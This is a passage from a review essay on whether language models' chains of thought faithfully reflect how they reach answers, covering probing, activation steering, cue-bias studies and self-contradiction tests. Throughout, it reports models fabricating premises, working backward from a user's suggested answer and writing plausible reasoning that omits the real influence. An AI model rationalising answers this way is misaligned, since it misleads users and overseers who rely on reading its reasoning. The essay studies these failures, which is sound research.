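Larger models relied less on their chains of thought. On seven of the eight tests, writing a chain changed the answer of a 13-billion-parameter model more often than that of a 175-billion-parameter model. Models with fewer than 13 billion parameters gained little accuracy from a chain, probably because they couldn't use one well. Lanham and colleagues also tested addition problems, whose difficulty they could control, and found that the chain mattered less for larger models and for easier problems.

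One would expect this if a model relies on its chain mainly when it can't compute the answer in a single forward pass. The contrast between algebra and science would then reflect what one assistant could do in 2023. Today's models can presumably solve many of those algebra problems without writing anything, so the chains they write for them may be post-hoc.

Cutting a chain short doesn't always show whether the model used it, though. A model that gives the same answer with and without its chain may still have used the chain when it had one, much as someone who knows the answer to a sum might still work it out on paper and report that result. Inserting a mistake helps separate the two cases because the chain then leads to a different answer from the one the model would give without it. Looking at the model's activations may also show whether the answer was present before the chain was written.

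### Reading the answer before the first word

Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso tested five instruction-tuned models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters, two from Google's Gemma 2 family and three from Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 family. The models answered four kinds of yes-or-no question: whether a sentence contains an anachronism, whether an action is socially acceptable, whether a statement about sport is plausible, and whether a conclusion follows from premises about, say, the order of books on a shelf. Each prompt included four worked examples and ended with an instruction to think step by step.

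The researchers recorded the activations $\mathbf{x}$ at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything. Using 500 questions, they averaged the activations for cases where the model went on to answer yes, did the same for no, and took the difference:

$$\mathbf{w} = \boldsymbol{\mu}_{\text{yes}} - \boldsymbol{\mu}_{\text{no}}$$

On 500 new questions, they scored each case by the cosine of the angle between $\mathbf{x}$ and $\mathbf{w}$. The AUC (the AUROC above, where 0.5 means guessing) measures how well these scores separate the cases where the model later says yes from those where it says no. They shuffled which answer was option A and which was B, so the probe couldn't succeed by detecting a preference for a letter.

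They also ran two tests, using 50 correctly answered questions for each model and task. In one, they replaced the chain with an ellipsis. In the other, they had GPT-5 make small edits to the chain so that it implied the opposite answer without stating it. The table gives the range across the five models, except for accuracy, which is an average.

| Task | AUC before the chain | Accuracy gained from the chain, in points | Answers changed by removing the chain | Answers changed by a misleading chain |
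|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anachronisms | 0.99–1.00 | +1.2 | 2–14% | 52–78% |
| Social acceptability | 0.99–1.00 | −0.2 | 0–2% | 10–38% |
| Sport | 0.81–0.96 | +9.4 | 10–52% | 16–54% |
| Logical deduction | 0.69–0.88 | +9.7 | 0–20% | 18–40% |

On anachronism questions, the probe predicts the smallest Qwen model's own answers, even when they are wrong. The model was right only 67% of the time after its chain of thought, yet the probe predicted its answers with an AUC of 0.988. A probe that detected only the correct answer could not have scored this high, because it would have failed whenever the model was wrong.

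Removing the chain of thought changed at most 20% of answers in 18 of the 20 pairs of model and task. A misleading chain changed more answers than removal did in 19 of the 20. The contrast was clearest on the anachronism questions, where the models didn't need a chain but a misleading one changed most of their answers. Cox and colleagues describe such answers as formed early but open to being overridden, so "settled" is too strong a word.

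The results for logical deduction don't fit well with the paper's treatment of the removal test as direct evidence that the answer comes before the chain. For the Qwen model with 3 billion parameters, the probe did poorly (0.69) and the chain raised accuracy by almost 11 points, yet removing the chain changed none of the 50 answers. The model may have computed those answers only when prompted for them, after the ellipsis. It had also got all 50 questions right, and the worked examples in the prompt still showed it how to reason. The removal test therefore shows that the model could do without the chain on those questions, but not that the answers existed before the chain.

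The larger Gemma model had the opposite result on sport. The probe reached 0.96, but replacing the chain with an ellipsis changed 52% of the answers. The same model was right 78% of the time when asked to answer without a chain, so the ellipsis itself may have disrupted its answers.

### Pushing the model toward the other answer

To find out whether the direction $\mathbf{w}$ affects the answer, Cox and colleagues used activation steering, which means adding a vector to a model's activations while it writes. At the layer where the probe worked best, they replaced the activations at each token after the prompt with

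$$\tilde{\mathbf{x}} = \mathbf{x} + \alpha \mathbf{w}$$

where a positive α pushes toward yes and a negative α pushes toward no. They used questions that the model had answered correctly and pushed toward the wrong answer, with α between 2 and 20 in size.

Steering far enough in any direction can break a model, and a broken model that guesses will change about half of its answers to yes-or-no questions. To control for this, they also steered along random directions perpendicular to $\mathbf{w}$ and of the same length, using a new one for each question. Steering along $\mathbf{w}$ changed more answers in every case. The gap was widest for the largest model in each family, because random steering affected those models less.

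When steering produced a wrong answer, the chain of thought often went wrong too, in one of two ways. Sometimes the model invented a premise. Asked whether it was plausible that Lionel Messi shot a free throw, one model normally gave a true premise and answered correctly. When steered toward yes, it wrote that Messi is a basketball player, from which the wrong answer follows. In other cases the premises were true but the conclusion didn't follow from them. One model wrote that limes were the cheapest fruit on a stall and then rejected the statement that they were the cheapest.

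Cox and colleagues argue that the invented premises show reasoning that still works, because the model has to find a falsehood that supports the required answer. The conclusions that don't follow suggest that the early answer can determine the final answer without going through the written reasoning. But many steered chains had both faults. In a random sample of 200 steered chains, drawn to check the automatic judge, the judge had originally labelled 108 as having both faults, 47 as having only false premises, and 40 as having only a conclusion that didn't follow. It mistakenly labelled the other five as sound. Chains with both faults became more common as the steering got stronger, which looks more like damage than like a model constructing support for an answer.

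Cox and colleagues acknowledge another gap in the experiment. They kept steering while the model wrote its final answer, so the steering may have changed the answer directly. A model could write an honest chain of reasoning about limes and still have its final answer flipped. Stopping the steering just before the answer would show whether the answer still changes without this direct effect.

Steering may also have changed what the model represented as fact. If it made the model treat Messi as a basketball player, then the chain of thought accurately described the model's altered state. This seems unlikely to explain every case, because a general disruption of sports facts wouldn't repeatedly produce the particular error that fits the question. But it can't be dismissed, since $\mathbf{w}$ doesn't seem to represent only a yes or no. When the researchers translated it into the nearest words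 in the model's vocabulary, they found general concepts such as "impossible" for the anachronism task. If a model represents the iPhone as impossible when it reads the question, and then writes that iPhones didn't exist in 1945, its reasoning is post-hoc but still gives the true reason for its answer.

*Inducing post-hoc chain-of-thought reasoning in LLMs on multiple-choice question answering tasks*, from the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, finds a "correctness direction" in the activations at the end of each answer option in three families of models. The models seem to rate each option as they read it. Steering the activations along this direction made the models write reasoning that supported whichever option the researchers had picked. Post-hoc reasoning was less common on questions that required step-by-step mathematics.

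Cox and colleagues also tested one reasoning model, GPT-OSS 20B, which OpenAI trained with reinforcement learning to write out long reasoning before answering. The probe's AUC was much lower than for the other models on every task except anachronisms. Steering changed barely more answers than the random directions did, even on anachronisms. Cox and colleagues suggest that such models work out more of the answer as they write their reasoning.

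That may be right, but the probe could also have missed something. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) compares two probes on DeepSeek-R1, another reasoning model. A linear probe applied to single tokens predicted the final answer to multiple-choice questions with 32% accuracy, while a probe that could combine activations from many tokens reached 88%. A simple probe can therefore fail on a reasoning model even when the information is present. The second probe's success doesn't show that the answer was there before the chain of thought, because that probe used much more information, including text the model had already written.

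### Working backwards from a suggested answer

An early answer can also come from the user. Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* traces this in the case mentioned earlier, where Claude was given a suggested result for a problem involving a cosine it couldn't compute. For example, if the problem is to multiply the cosine of some large number by 5, and the user says the result should be 4, a model can internally divide 4 by 5, write that the cosine is 0.8, and then multiply 0.8 by 5 to arrive at 4. The written reasoning doesn't show that the model got 0.8 by working backward from the user's answer.

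The cosine in this chain is made up, but a reader would take it as evidence for the result. Pretraining could teach this habit, since the text includes homework like that of the pupil who copied 1,692 and filled in the steps. But Claude's later training may also have rewarded agreeing with users, and we can't tell from the trace which of these mattered.

The trace covers only a few prompts. In *Detecting Motivated Reasoning in the Internal Representations of Language Models*, Mirtaheri and Belkin looked for the same kind of rationalising across several model families and datasets, and their probes could identify it even where the text showed little sign of it. They report that, in a tuned Qwen model, a probe at the end of the chain of thought could consistently recover the option the user had hinted at. If the model is about to choose that option, such a probe might only be detecting the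 coming answer. Probes applied before the chain starts are stronger evidence, because the model could still reason its way to a different answer.

### How difficulty changes the role of the chain

If early answers depend on how much a model can compute in one forward pass, they should become less common as questions get harder. Xu and colleagues tested this on 12 tasks by training small networks to predict the final answer from the model's activations at each point in the chain of thought. They tested Qwen3-32B, which can reason at length before answering, and a smaller model they had trained on the tasks.

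On parity questions, the probe found no early answer. For the smaller model, it gave the right final answer an average probability of 0.49, 0.51 and 0.51 after the model had counted the fourth-, third- and second-last digits. After the last digit, the average rose to 0.97. On questions of common sense and general knowledge, the probe did much better than chance within the first few tokens.

Even there, the probe's early prediction was right less often on almost every task than the answer the same model gave when told to skip the chain of thought. Xu and colleagues conclude that a model starts with a vague sense of the answer rather than a finished plan. A better probe might have found more, but their result is a reason not to assume that a model has settled on an answer just because a probe can decode it.

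Xu and colleagues could still use the early signal to decide when to cut off Qwen3-32B's chain. When the signal gave a very confident prediction, they stopped the chain and asked for the answer immediately. They did this on 16% of common-sense questions, 12% of general-knowledge questions and no parity questions. Accuracy across all the tasks fell by only 0.03 points, so the chain would have made almost no difference on the questions where they cut it off.

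In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) studied difficulty by inserting mistakes into chains of reasoning that had led Gemma 2 9B to a correct answer. They corrupted one step, deleted everything after it, and had the model continue. They sorted the results by whether the model silently ignored the mistake, openly corrected it, or followed it to a wrong answer.

| Questions | Model's normal accuracy | Ignored silently | Corrected openly | Followed to a wrong answer |
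|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 86.5% | 94.5% | 1.6% | 3.9% |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 74.8% | 41.5% | 36.3% | 22.3% |
| BIG-Bench Hard (difficult reasoning) | 57.9% | 37.4% | 21.7% | 40.9% |

The last column is the most reliable. Two human annotators agreed in all 500 cases on whether the mistake had led to a wrong answer. Whether the other cases count as silence or open correction depends heavily on the instructions given to the automatic judge.

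The mistakes in the mathematics questions were changed numbers or operations, while those in the other sets were errors such as false claims and bad analogies, so comparing the sets mixes the effect of difficulty with that of the type of mistake. Within general knowledge, where the types were the same throughout, the model still followed anywhere from 7.5% of the mistakes in high-school psychology to 53.7% in global facts. Jia and Mu also tried verbal mistakes on the school mathematics, where the model followed 6.5% of them, and numerical mistakes on harder arithmetic, where it followed 64.5%. They attribute to difficulty 98.8% of the variation that their statistical model explains.

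That figure probably understates the effect of the type of mistake. On three computational tasks that include the harder arithmetic, the model followed only 19% to 24% of verbal mistakes, compared with 64.5% for numerical ones. Harder questions could also raise the numbers in the last column even if the model relies on its chain no more than before. A model that gets 58% of questions right may go wrong on a second attempt regardless of the corrupted step. When the annotators reviewed a sample of wrong answers from BIG-Bench Hard, they judged that the model had ignored the inserted mistake in 40% of them. The trend across difficulty is believable, especially since Lanham and colleagues found a similar one with addition, but 41% overstates how often the model relies on its chain in the hardest set.

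The school mathematics problems also complicate the account in which the model settles its answer in a single forward pass. They take several steps, and Gemma 2 9B may not be able to do all the steps in one pass. But a model can ignore a corrupted step without already having the final answer, by redoing that step from the numbers in the question without writing the correction down. This is a different kind of unfaithfulness, because the answer depends on work the model did while writing the chain but left out of it.

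### Whether keeping an early answer is a fault

Cox and colleagues defend part of this behaviour. Suppose an assistant could answer a question correctly in one forward pass, but its chain of thought contains a mistake. It can give the answer it would have given anyway, or the wrong one the chain implies. Most users would prefer the right answer, even though giving it makes the chain unfaithful. Cox and colleagues add that a model with limited computing time gains little from re-deriving an answer it could already give with confidence.

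The defence holds up when put into numbers. Imagine that a model's early answers to some kind of yes-or-no question are right 95% of the time, its chains are right 80% of the time, and the two go wrong independently. When they disagree, the odds in favour of the early answer are

$$\frac{0.95}{0.05} \div \frac{0.80}{0.20} = 19 \div 4 = 4.75$$

so it is right about 83% of the time, and the model should keep it. If early answers were right only 60% of the time, the odds would drop to 1.5 ÷ 4 ≈ 0.38, and the model should follow the chain. A system that aimed only for right answers would therefore ignore its chains on easy questions and obey them on hard ones, which is roughly what the experiments found.

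But this justifies only the answer, not the written reasoning, because the assistant could keep its early answer and also write that the faulty step was wrong. On school mathematics, Jia and Mu counted an open correction in only 1.6% of cases. The true rate may be even lower, because their annotators thought the automatic judge tended to count open corrections where there were none. A user who reads a faulty derivation followed by a correct answer can't tell where the answer came from.

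The defence also works only if the early answer is good. When that answer comes from a user's mistaken hint, the same behaviour produces a wrong answer and a derivation that supports it. The Messi chain shows what this can look like, although the researchers had put that error into the network themselves.

Monitoring a model by reading its chain of thought is most useful on questions the model can't answer without written steps. Jia and Mu conclude that the chain tells monitors nothing on easy tasks, and that on hard tasks the model follows an error before anyone can step in. The second conclusion seems too pessimistic. If a model follows its chain into an error, the error is written in the chain, and someone who checks it before acting on the answer has a chance of catching it.

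Outcome RL appears to change how models handle mistakes in their reasoning. Jia and Mu also tested a small model that was exposed to reinforcement learning only indirectly, through training on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1. It followed inserted mistakes much less often than the ordinary assistants did. Its reasoning wasn't necessarily more faithful, though, because a model can avoid following a mistake by silently ignoring it as well as by openly correcting it.

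### Whether base models settle answers early too

Almost all the evidence in this section comes from tuned models, so tuning might have created the early answers, strengthened them, or only taught the models to stick to them.

Dong and colleagues come closest to testing this. They gave multiple-choice questions about common sense and social situations to four base models with 7 or 8 billion parameters (from the Llama 2, Llama 3, Mistral and Qwen2 families) and to their tuned versions. The models had to give a short reason before choosing an option. A small neural network predicted each model's choice from its activations on the prompt alone, and did clearly better than chance for both base and tuned models.

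Dong and colleagues infer that models learn during pretraining to represent such choices in advance. The result suggests that an early answer can exist without tuning. But the questions were so easy that the probe might have detected the correct option rather than the model's choice. The probe could also find more complicated patterns than a linear probe can. The researchers ran no steering experiments, so they can't say whether the base models used the information. They also had no copies of the models from before midtraining, so what they call pretraining may include the effects of midtraining.

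*Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) compares the base and tuned versions of Gemma 2 2B, one of the models that Cox and colleagues probed. It looks for tasks on which the model plans, meaning that it represents a later part of its answer and works toward it. The base model solved only 7 of the 13 tasks on which the tuned model planned, but in many cases it planned too. On a question about tetrahedral numbers, both versions planned the right continuation, but the base model also planned a wrong one that led to an incorrect formula. In this example, tuning seems to have helped the model choose better between plans it could already form.

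Nobody appears to have published results from running Cox and colleagues' probe and steering on the base versions of their five models. This should be practical, because their prompts already contain four worked examples, and a base model can continue that pattern without being tuned as an assistant. If the probe does about as well on the base models and steering changes their answers, the models were already computing answers early before they were tuned. If misleading chains of thought also change the base models' answers much more often than the tuned models' answers, the models learned in pretraining to compute answers early and learned in tuning to hold on to them.

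## Answer biases and word frequencies that the reasoning leaves out

A model may settle on an answer early without working it out, because it favours one word, one position in a list or one pattern over the alternatives. Next-token training gives a model many such biases because they help it predict text.

Imagine a corpus of four-option quizzes with explained answers. In 99% of the quizzes, the author shuffles the options, and in the other 1% the author always lists the right option first. A model has just read five questions in one quiz, and the answer to each was (A). Shuffling produces such a run only once in 4⁵ = 1,024 quizzes, so the odds that this author doesn't shuffle are

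$$\frac{0.01}{0.99} \times 1{,}024 \approx 10.3$$

or about 91%. The model should therefore give (A) a probability of about 93% on the sixth question before reading it.

The explanations in these quizzes never mention the run of (A)s. As with the stocking transcripts, a model that predicts these quizzes well will choose an answer partly by its position, then explain the choice by the answer's content.

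Because of the pattern, (A) starts out about 42 times as likely as any other option in this example, but a model with strong evidence for (C) should still choose (C). Such preferences should matter most when the model doesn't know the answer.

### A bias and silence about it

Here, a model is biased if something irrelevant to the right answer changes which answer it gives. Its reasoning is unfaithful about the bias only if it doesn't mention that influence. A model that writes "you suggested 69, so I'll go with 69" is biased but open about it. If the suggestion didn't affect the model's answer, leaving it out of the reasoning hides no bias.

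*Beyond Accuracy* (2026) measures the two separately. It takes school mathematics problems and adds irrelevant sentences, a number close to the right answer, or a friend's wrong answer, such as 69 when the right answer is 71. An automatic judge then decides whether the response acknowledges the addition. The judge counts an acknowledgment only if a flag word and a reference to the addition appear in the same sentence, so it will miss some acknowledgments that span two sentences.

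A model's bias and its failure to mention that bias can also come from different stages of training. A model might learn to follow a pattern during pretraining, then learn during tuning to write tidy explanations that leave the pattern out. To show that a base model's reasoning is unfaithful, researchers therefore have to find a bias and also check whether the reasoning it writes mentions that bias.

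### Patterns and suggestions in the prompt

Turpin and colleagues gave the first large demonstration that models' written reasoning can leave out such biases. In one test, the answer to every worked example in the prompt was (A). In another, the user suggested an answer. Both cues made models choose wrong answers more often, and the models wrote reasoning that justified those answers without mentioning the cue.

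*Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought* (Chua, Rees and colleagues, 2024) extended the tests from three kinds of bias to nine, using OpenAI's GPT-3.5. For most of these biases, the researchers pointed the cue at a wrong option and measured how much more often the model chose that option with the cue than without it. The table gives six of the results.

| Cue | Increase in choosing the wrong option, in percentage points |
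|---|---|
| An argument for the wrong option | 67 |
| A black square, which marked the right answers in the examples | 52 |
| The same question among the examples, with a wrong answer | 36 |
| A wrong answer already written in the model's own turn | 33 |
| The user's suggestion | 23 |
| An irrelevant fact about the wrong option | 14 |

These increases mostly lowered accuracy. The only exceptions were questions on which the model would otherwise have picked a different wrong option.

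Chua and colleagues then read 1,040 answers in which GPT-3.5 or one of two fine-tuned versions of it had followed a cue. They found no mention of most of the cues. They found mentions of the user's suggestion in 4% of the GPT-3.5 cases they checked, and of the argument for a wrong option also in 4%.

The reasoning often looked sound too. On one question, GPT-3.5 normally reasoned that oil spills reduce the nutrients available to plants, which supports option A. When the prompt favoured option B, it argued that oil can break down and increase the nutrients overall. On a set of general-knowledge questions, 27.2% of all its responses to biased prompts were biased but gave valid reasoning for their answer.

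Chua and colleagues tried to reduce the bias by training GPT-3.5 to write the same reasoning with a cue as it had written without one, using only user suggestions as cues. The effect of a suggestion fell from 23 points to 3, and the average effect of the other eight biases fell from 43 to 27. But in the cases they checked where the trained model still followed a suggestion, its reasoning never mentioned the suggestion.

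None of this shows where the biases came from. The black-square bias is the best candidate for one that came from pretraining, because a square is not in itself evidence for any answer. The model has to learn what the square signals from the examples in the prompt, and next-token training rewards continuing a pattern. But GPT-3.5 had already been tuned as an assistant, so its behaviour doesn't show that it had this bias before tuning.

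A model's tendency to agree with a user's suggestion has two plausible sources. In ordinary text, what follows a stated opinion often agrees with it, so a model could learn to agree during pretraining. The judges in preference tuning may also prefer responses that agree with them. The experiments on GPT-3.5 can't distinguish between these sources. Fine-tuning reduced the effect, but training can suppress a habit whether the model learned it in pretraining or in preference tuning.

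The evidence on answer positions is weaker. Chua and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 which of two responses was better, then swapped their order and asked again. The model changed its choice 51% of the time. They compare this with a baseline of zero, but a model that guessed at random would change its choice half the time. GPT-3.5 may have favoured one position on many questions, or it may have had no consistent preference between the responses. Text whose answer keys favour one position could teach a model a real preference for that position, as in the quiz example, but this is an assumption.

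Social stereotypes were the third kind of bias that Turpin and colleagues studied. A model can learn a stereotype in training, such as an association between nursing and women, so the prompt doesn't need a planted cue. For *Mechanics of Bias and Reasoning* (2026), three researchers annotated 257 chains of thought on questions that can reveal gender bias. The reasoning was about equally coherent whatever kind of answer it led to. Some chains openly stated a bias, but others were logically correct and still ended in a biased answer.

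The most obvious source of such associations is pretraining text, but the study examines the effect of asking for a chain of thought, not of a training stage. Tuning could strengthen or weaken an association, or it could leave the association in place and teach the model not to state it.

### Asking the same question both ways round

In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2026) looked for unfaithful reasoning without planting cues, since real users rarely put marks such as black squares beside the right answers. They asked models pairs of plain factual questions, such as whether X is bigger than Y and whether Y is bigger than X. Exactly one question in each pair should be answered Yes.

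They built 4,834 pairs about books, films, people, places and other subjects, using mostly obscure examples. They then collected ten responses to each question from 15 tuned models and one base model. A pair counts as unfaithful if it meets all of these conditions:

- The model answers one question correctly at least 50 percentage points more often than the other.
- Across all questions of the same type (for example, whether one book is shorter than another), the model leans toward Yes or No by at least 5 points from an even split.
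- The correct answer to the question it does worse on goes against that lean.

For example, suppose a model says Yes to 58% of questions about whether one book is shorter than another. On one pair, it gives the correct Yes ten times out of ten but the correct No only four times out of ten. This pair counts because the model's lean toward Yes could explain the wrong answers. It would not count if the model leaned toward No on questions of this type.

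Gemini 1.5 Pro contradicted itself about the lengths of the novels *The Great Hunt* and *House of Leaves*. It consistently put *House of Leaves* at around 700 pages. When asked whether *The Great Hunt* was longer, it gave that book more than 800 pages in seven of ten responses. When asked whether *House of Leaves* was longer, it gave *The Great Hunt* about 600 pages every time. Each figure supports a Yes to the question asked, and a user who asks only one question of such a pair would not notice the contradiction. On a pair about American postcodes, some responses claimed that the numbers rise from west to east, and some responses to the reversed question claimed the opposite.

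The table shows how often Arcuschin and colleagues found unfaithful pairs in nine of the 16 setups. All of these models date from 2024 or 2025.

| Model | Unfaithful pairs |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 13.49% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 7.42% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 6.54% |
| Llama 3.1 70B (base model) | 3.25% |
| Llama 3.3 70B Instruct | 2.09% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without extended thinking | 1.84% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.37% |
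| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, up to 64,000 tokens of thinking | 0.25% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, up to 1,024 tokens of thinking | 0.04% |

The lowest rate, 0.04%, represents two pairs. It is this low partly because the model often declined to answer. With 1,024 tokens of thinking, Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed to give a definite answer in at least one of its ten responses to 27.1% of the questions, compared with 6.5% when it had 64,000 tokens. Arcuschin and colleagues inspected the difference and found that the longer reasoning sometimes made up reasons for a Yes or No where the shorter reasoning had ended in a refusal.

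### Why the earlier rates were higher

Earlier versions of the paper reported higher rates, from 3.2% to 19.6%. Arcuschin and colleagues attribute the drop to better filtering of ambiguous questions. If a question has two reasonable readings, a model can say Yes in both orders without contradicting itself, and the test would wrongly count this as unfaithful.

One of the paper's own examples is ambiguous. The question is whether the Venezuelan city of Mérida has a smaller area than Pavlohrad, a city in Ukraine. Spanish Wikipedia lists Mérida's area as about 27 square kilometres and English Wikipedia as about 59, so the answer may depend on which boundary the model uses. Over five rounds, the researchers inspected dozens of questions of each kind and changed the filter to remove each new type of ambiguity they found.

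To estimate how much ambiguity was left, one of the paper's authors labelled 300 pairs that had passed the filter and judged 2% of them ambiguous. At that rate, the full set would contain about 97 ambiguous pairs. GPT-4o-mini had about 652 unfaithful pairs, so ambiguity can't explain most of them. DeepSeek R1 had only about 18, and ambiguity could explain all of them, as it could for the other models with the lowest rates. The test is therefore good evidence that some models contradict themselves in line with a bias toward one answer, but it can't establish that the models with the lowest rates ever do.

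### Whether the lean comes before the facts

The contradictions might also arise because changing the order of a question changes which facts the model recalls, and those facts then determine its answer. In that case, the reasoning would be inconsistent between the two orders, but each chain of thought could still show how the model reached its answer. Arcuschin and colleagues say they haven't settled whether the recalled facts determine the answer or the reverse.

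There is evidence that recall isn't the whole explanation. Eight models each had at least 30 unfaithful pairs, and they changed their argument without changing their facts in a median of 18% of those pairs. Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, nearly always denied that the Ajay River in India is south of Salar de Arizaro in Argentina, usually by comparing their latitudes. When asked whether Salar de Arizaro is south of the Ajay River, it still recalled the right continents but said No in 63% of responses, often arguing that "south of" means little for places on different continents.

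But in a median of 52% of unfaithful pairs, the model changed the facts it stated and kept the same argument. In one of the clearest cases, Claude 3.7 Sonnet can't reliably recall the release date of *Puratchikkaaran*, a Tamil film. When asked for the date directly, it either answered that it had no information or gave years from 1987 to 2014. Yet with extended thinking, it answered Yes in 25 of 25 responses when asked whether *Taal*, a film from 1999, came out later than *Puratchikkaaran*. It also answered Yes in 23 of 25 when asked the reverse, moving the unknown date to the other side of 1999. Random recall should not produce dates that fit a Yes so reliably in both orders. The model expressed uncertainty about the dates in 32% of its thinking traces, but never in the answer it gave the user.

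The researchers also trained a linear probe on Llama 3.3 70B Instruct to predict how far the model would lean toward Yes on each type of question. They trained it on activations from the prompt, before the model had written any reasoning, and tested it on subjects left out of training. The best probe explained about 67% of the variation in the lean, but that figure is probably somewhat optimistic because they chose the probe from many layers and positions in the prompt. They didn't alter the activations to see whether the answers changed, so the model may not use this information.

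The comparison between the two Llama models is the only evidence in this section from a base model. The base model had a higher rate than the tuned one, 3.25% against 2.09%, and the margins of error don't overlap. This suggests that tuning isn't needed to produce the pattern. Arcuschin and colleagues conclude that the habit of agreeing with users, which models acquire in RLHF, can't fully explain this kind of unfaithfulness. That seems right, since a question about page counts contains no opinion to agree with.

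This isn't a clean test of pretraining, though. To get the base model to reason, the researchers gave it five worked examples written by Llama 3.3 70B Instruct. The base model may have copied some of the tuned model's habits from those examples, and may also have learned some in midtraining. The test also doesn't identify what in the training text would produce a lean toward one answer. A surplus of "yes" over "no" on the web wouldn't be enough to explain it, because the lean varies with the question's subject and how the comparison is worded.

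### Common words and a simple cipher

Word frequency has the most direct link to pretraining because it is a property of the pretraining text. *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought* (Prabhakar, Griffiths and McCoy, 2024) studied its effect with shift ciphers, which move each letter a fixed number of places forward in the alphabet. With a shift of 3, known as rot-3, "cat" becomes "fdw". Decoding a word means moving each letter back the same number of places.

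In one experiment, GPT-4 had to decode seven-letter strings one letter at a time and then write out the whole word. The right answers ranged from common words such as "mariner" and "paywall" to nonsense such as "xcbrouw". They were ranked by the probability that GPT-2, an early language model, gave each one.

With a shift of 13, GPT-4 decoded 70% of the most probable words but only 26% of the least probable strings. The table gives counts for two shifts, with 100 strings in each row. (The totals are sums of the counts in the paper.)

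| Shift and type of string | All letters right | Final word right | Wrong letters, right word | Right letters, wrong word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4, common words | 26 | 53 | 34 | 7 |
| 4, nonsense | 21 | 8 | 1 | 14 |
| 13, common words | 16 | 70 | 55 | 1 |
| 13, nonsense | 16 | 26 | 19 | 9 |

GPT-4 decoded the letters about equally well for common words and nonsense. Nearly all of the difference in final accuracy arose when it combined the letters into a word. At a shift of 13, it got 70 common words right, but in 55 of those cases the letters it had just written spelled something else. At a shift of 4, it decoded every letter of 21 nonsense strings correctly, then wrote a different final word for 14 of them.

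The final word therefore often doesn't match the written steps, which Prabhakar and colleagues count as unfaithful reasoning. The mismatch usually helps with common words and often hurts with nonsense. It is easier to catch than the other biases in this section because a reader can compare the letters in the steps with the final word, but GPT-4's written steps don't explain why the two differ.

In another experiment, the researchers told GPT-4 to replace each decoded letter with an asterisk and to think about the letter without revealing it. Its accuracy fell to about what it had been with no reasoning steps, which was zero at most shifts. Its guesses included "encryption", "Javascript" and "Instagram", which are all familiar words, mostly with some link to codes or computing.

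### When a common word outweighs a wrong letter

One would expect this effect from a system that predicts the most likely word given everything written so far. Suppose a model decoding a word has written the letters S, T, A, Z. The original word could be "staz", if the model decoded every letter correctly, or "stay", if it got the last one wrong.

For this invented example, suppose the model gets each letter right 90% of the time and spreads its mistakes evenly over the other 25 letters. The chance that it writes Z at the end is 0.9 if the word is "staz" and 0.1 / 25 = 0.004 if the word is "stay". The first three letters fit both words equally well, so the letters favour "staz" by 0.9 / 0.004 = 225 to 1.

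Now suppose that "stay" is 10,000 times as common as "staz". By Bayes' rule, the odds for "stay" are

$$\frac{P(\text{stay} \mid \text{S,T,A,Z})}{P(\text{staz} \mid \text{S,T,A,Z})} = 10{,}000 \times \frac{0.004}{0.9} \approx 44$$

so "stay" has a probability of about 98%, and the model writes it despite the Z. If the code really did stand for "stay", this corrects the mistake. If it stood for "staz", the model has turned a correct decoding into a wrong answer.

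If two letters disagreed with the common word, the evidence against it would be 225² ≈ 50,600 to 1, and the model should keep the letters it wrote. On this account, a model that decodes more reliably should also be more faithful to its letters. If it got 99.99% of letters right, a single Z would favour "staz" by about 250,000 to 1, enough to outweigh the frequency of "stay".

GPT-4's results at a shift of 4 fit this account, but something else seems to be involved at a shift of 13. This is by far the most common shift in web text, because people on forums often use rot-13 to hide spoilers and puzzle solutions. GPT-4's accuracy rises sharply at 13, even though that shift should be the hardest (a shift of 25 is easy because one can go forward by 1 instead). Prabhakar and colleagues suggest that the model may have learned a direct route from the coded text to the original, which it can use alongside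 its written letters. The results on nonsense strings, where favouring common words couldn't have helped, support this. GPT-4 recovered from wrong letters on 19 of these strings at a shift of 13, compared with one at a shift of 4.

The case for pretraining as the cause is stronger here than for any of the other biases. The probabilities that predict GPT-4's errors come from GPT-2, which had not been tuned as an assistant, and the frequencies of the shifts come from a large collection of web text. Both had a clear statistical effect after the researchers controlled for difficulty. A model almost certainly learns word frequencies during pretraining, when it sees most of its text.

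It is still unclear how the model came to answer with a common word instead of the one spelled by the letters it wrote. Prabhakar and colleagues tested GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3.1 405B, all tuned models, so the behavior could have come from tuning. Running the same test on a base model would help settle this. A stronger test would be to train two small models on text in which different words are common and see whether their corrections differ accordingly.

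### Asking for a wrong derivation outright

If models could easily write a convincing argument for any answer, good reasoning could conceal any bias. In *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) tried to generate such arguments. They wanted training data like the unfaithful reasoning that Turpin and colleagues had found, so they asked Qwen3-8B, a small tuned model, for confident derivations of arbitrary wrong answers. Only 3% of the samples were usable, because the model solved the problems correctly and stayed faithful. A stronger model produced 6% usable samples, and it also tended to find the right solution and then contradict itself.

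This is evidence against the idea that these models can rationalise anything equally well, but it doesn't show that they rarely rationalise. A bias is least likely to prevail when it favours an arbitrary wrong answer to a problem the model can solve, because the model has strong evidence for a different answer. It can prevail much more easily on a question like the unknown date of *Puratchikkaaran*. Qwen3-8B was also asked to defend a false answer, whereas GPT-3.5 was drawn toward false answers without being told to defend them when it produced coherent biased reasoning in 27.2% of its responses. And because Qwen3-8B had been tuned, its failure to comply doesn't show what pretraining alone would have produced.

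Sutradhar and Roger had more success when they filtered samples from a version of the model partway through their own training, keeping only derivations that never backtracked. About 80% of the samples passed. In these, the model reasoned correctly and then switched its final answer to the one suggested in the prompt without saying so. Similarly, GPT-4 decoded every letter of a nonsense string and then wrote a different word. A reader can catch this kind of unfaithfulness by checking the last step. Catching the kind that Arcuschin and colleagues found would require looking up the page count of *The Great Hunt* or asking the question the other way round.

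## Shortcuts learned while training on worked steps

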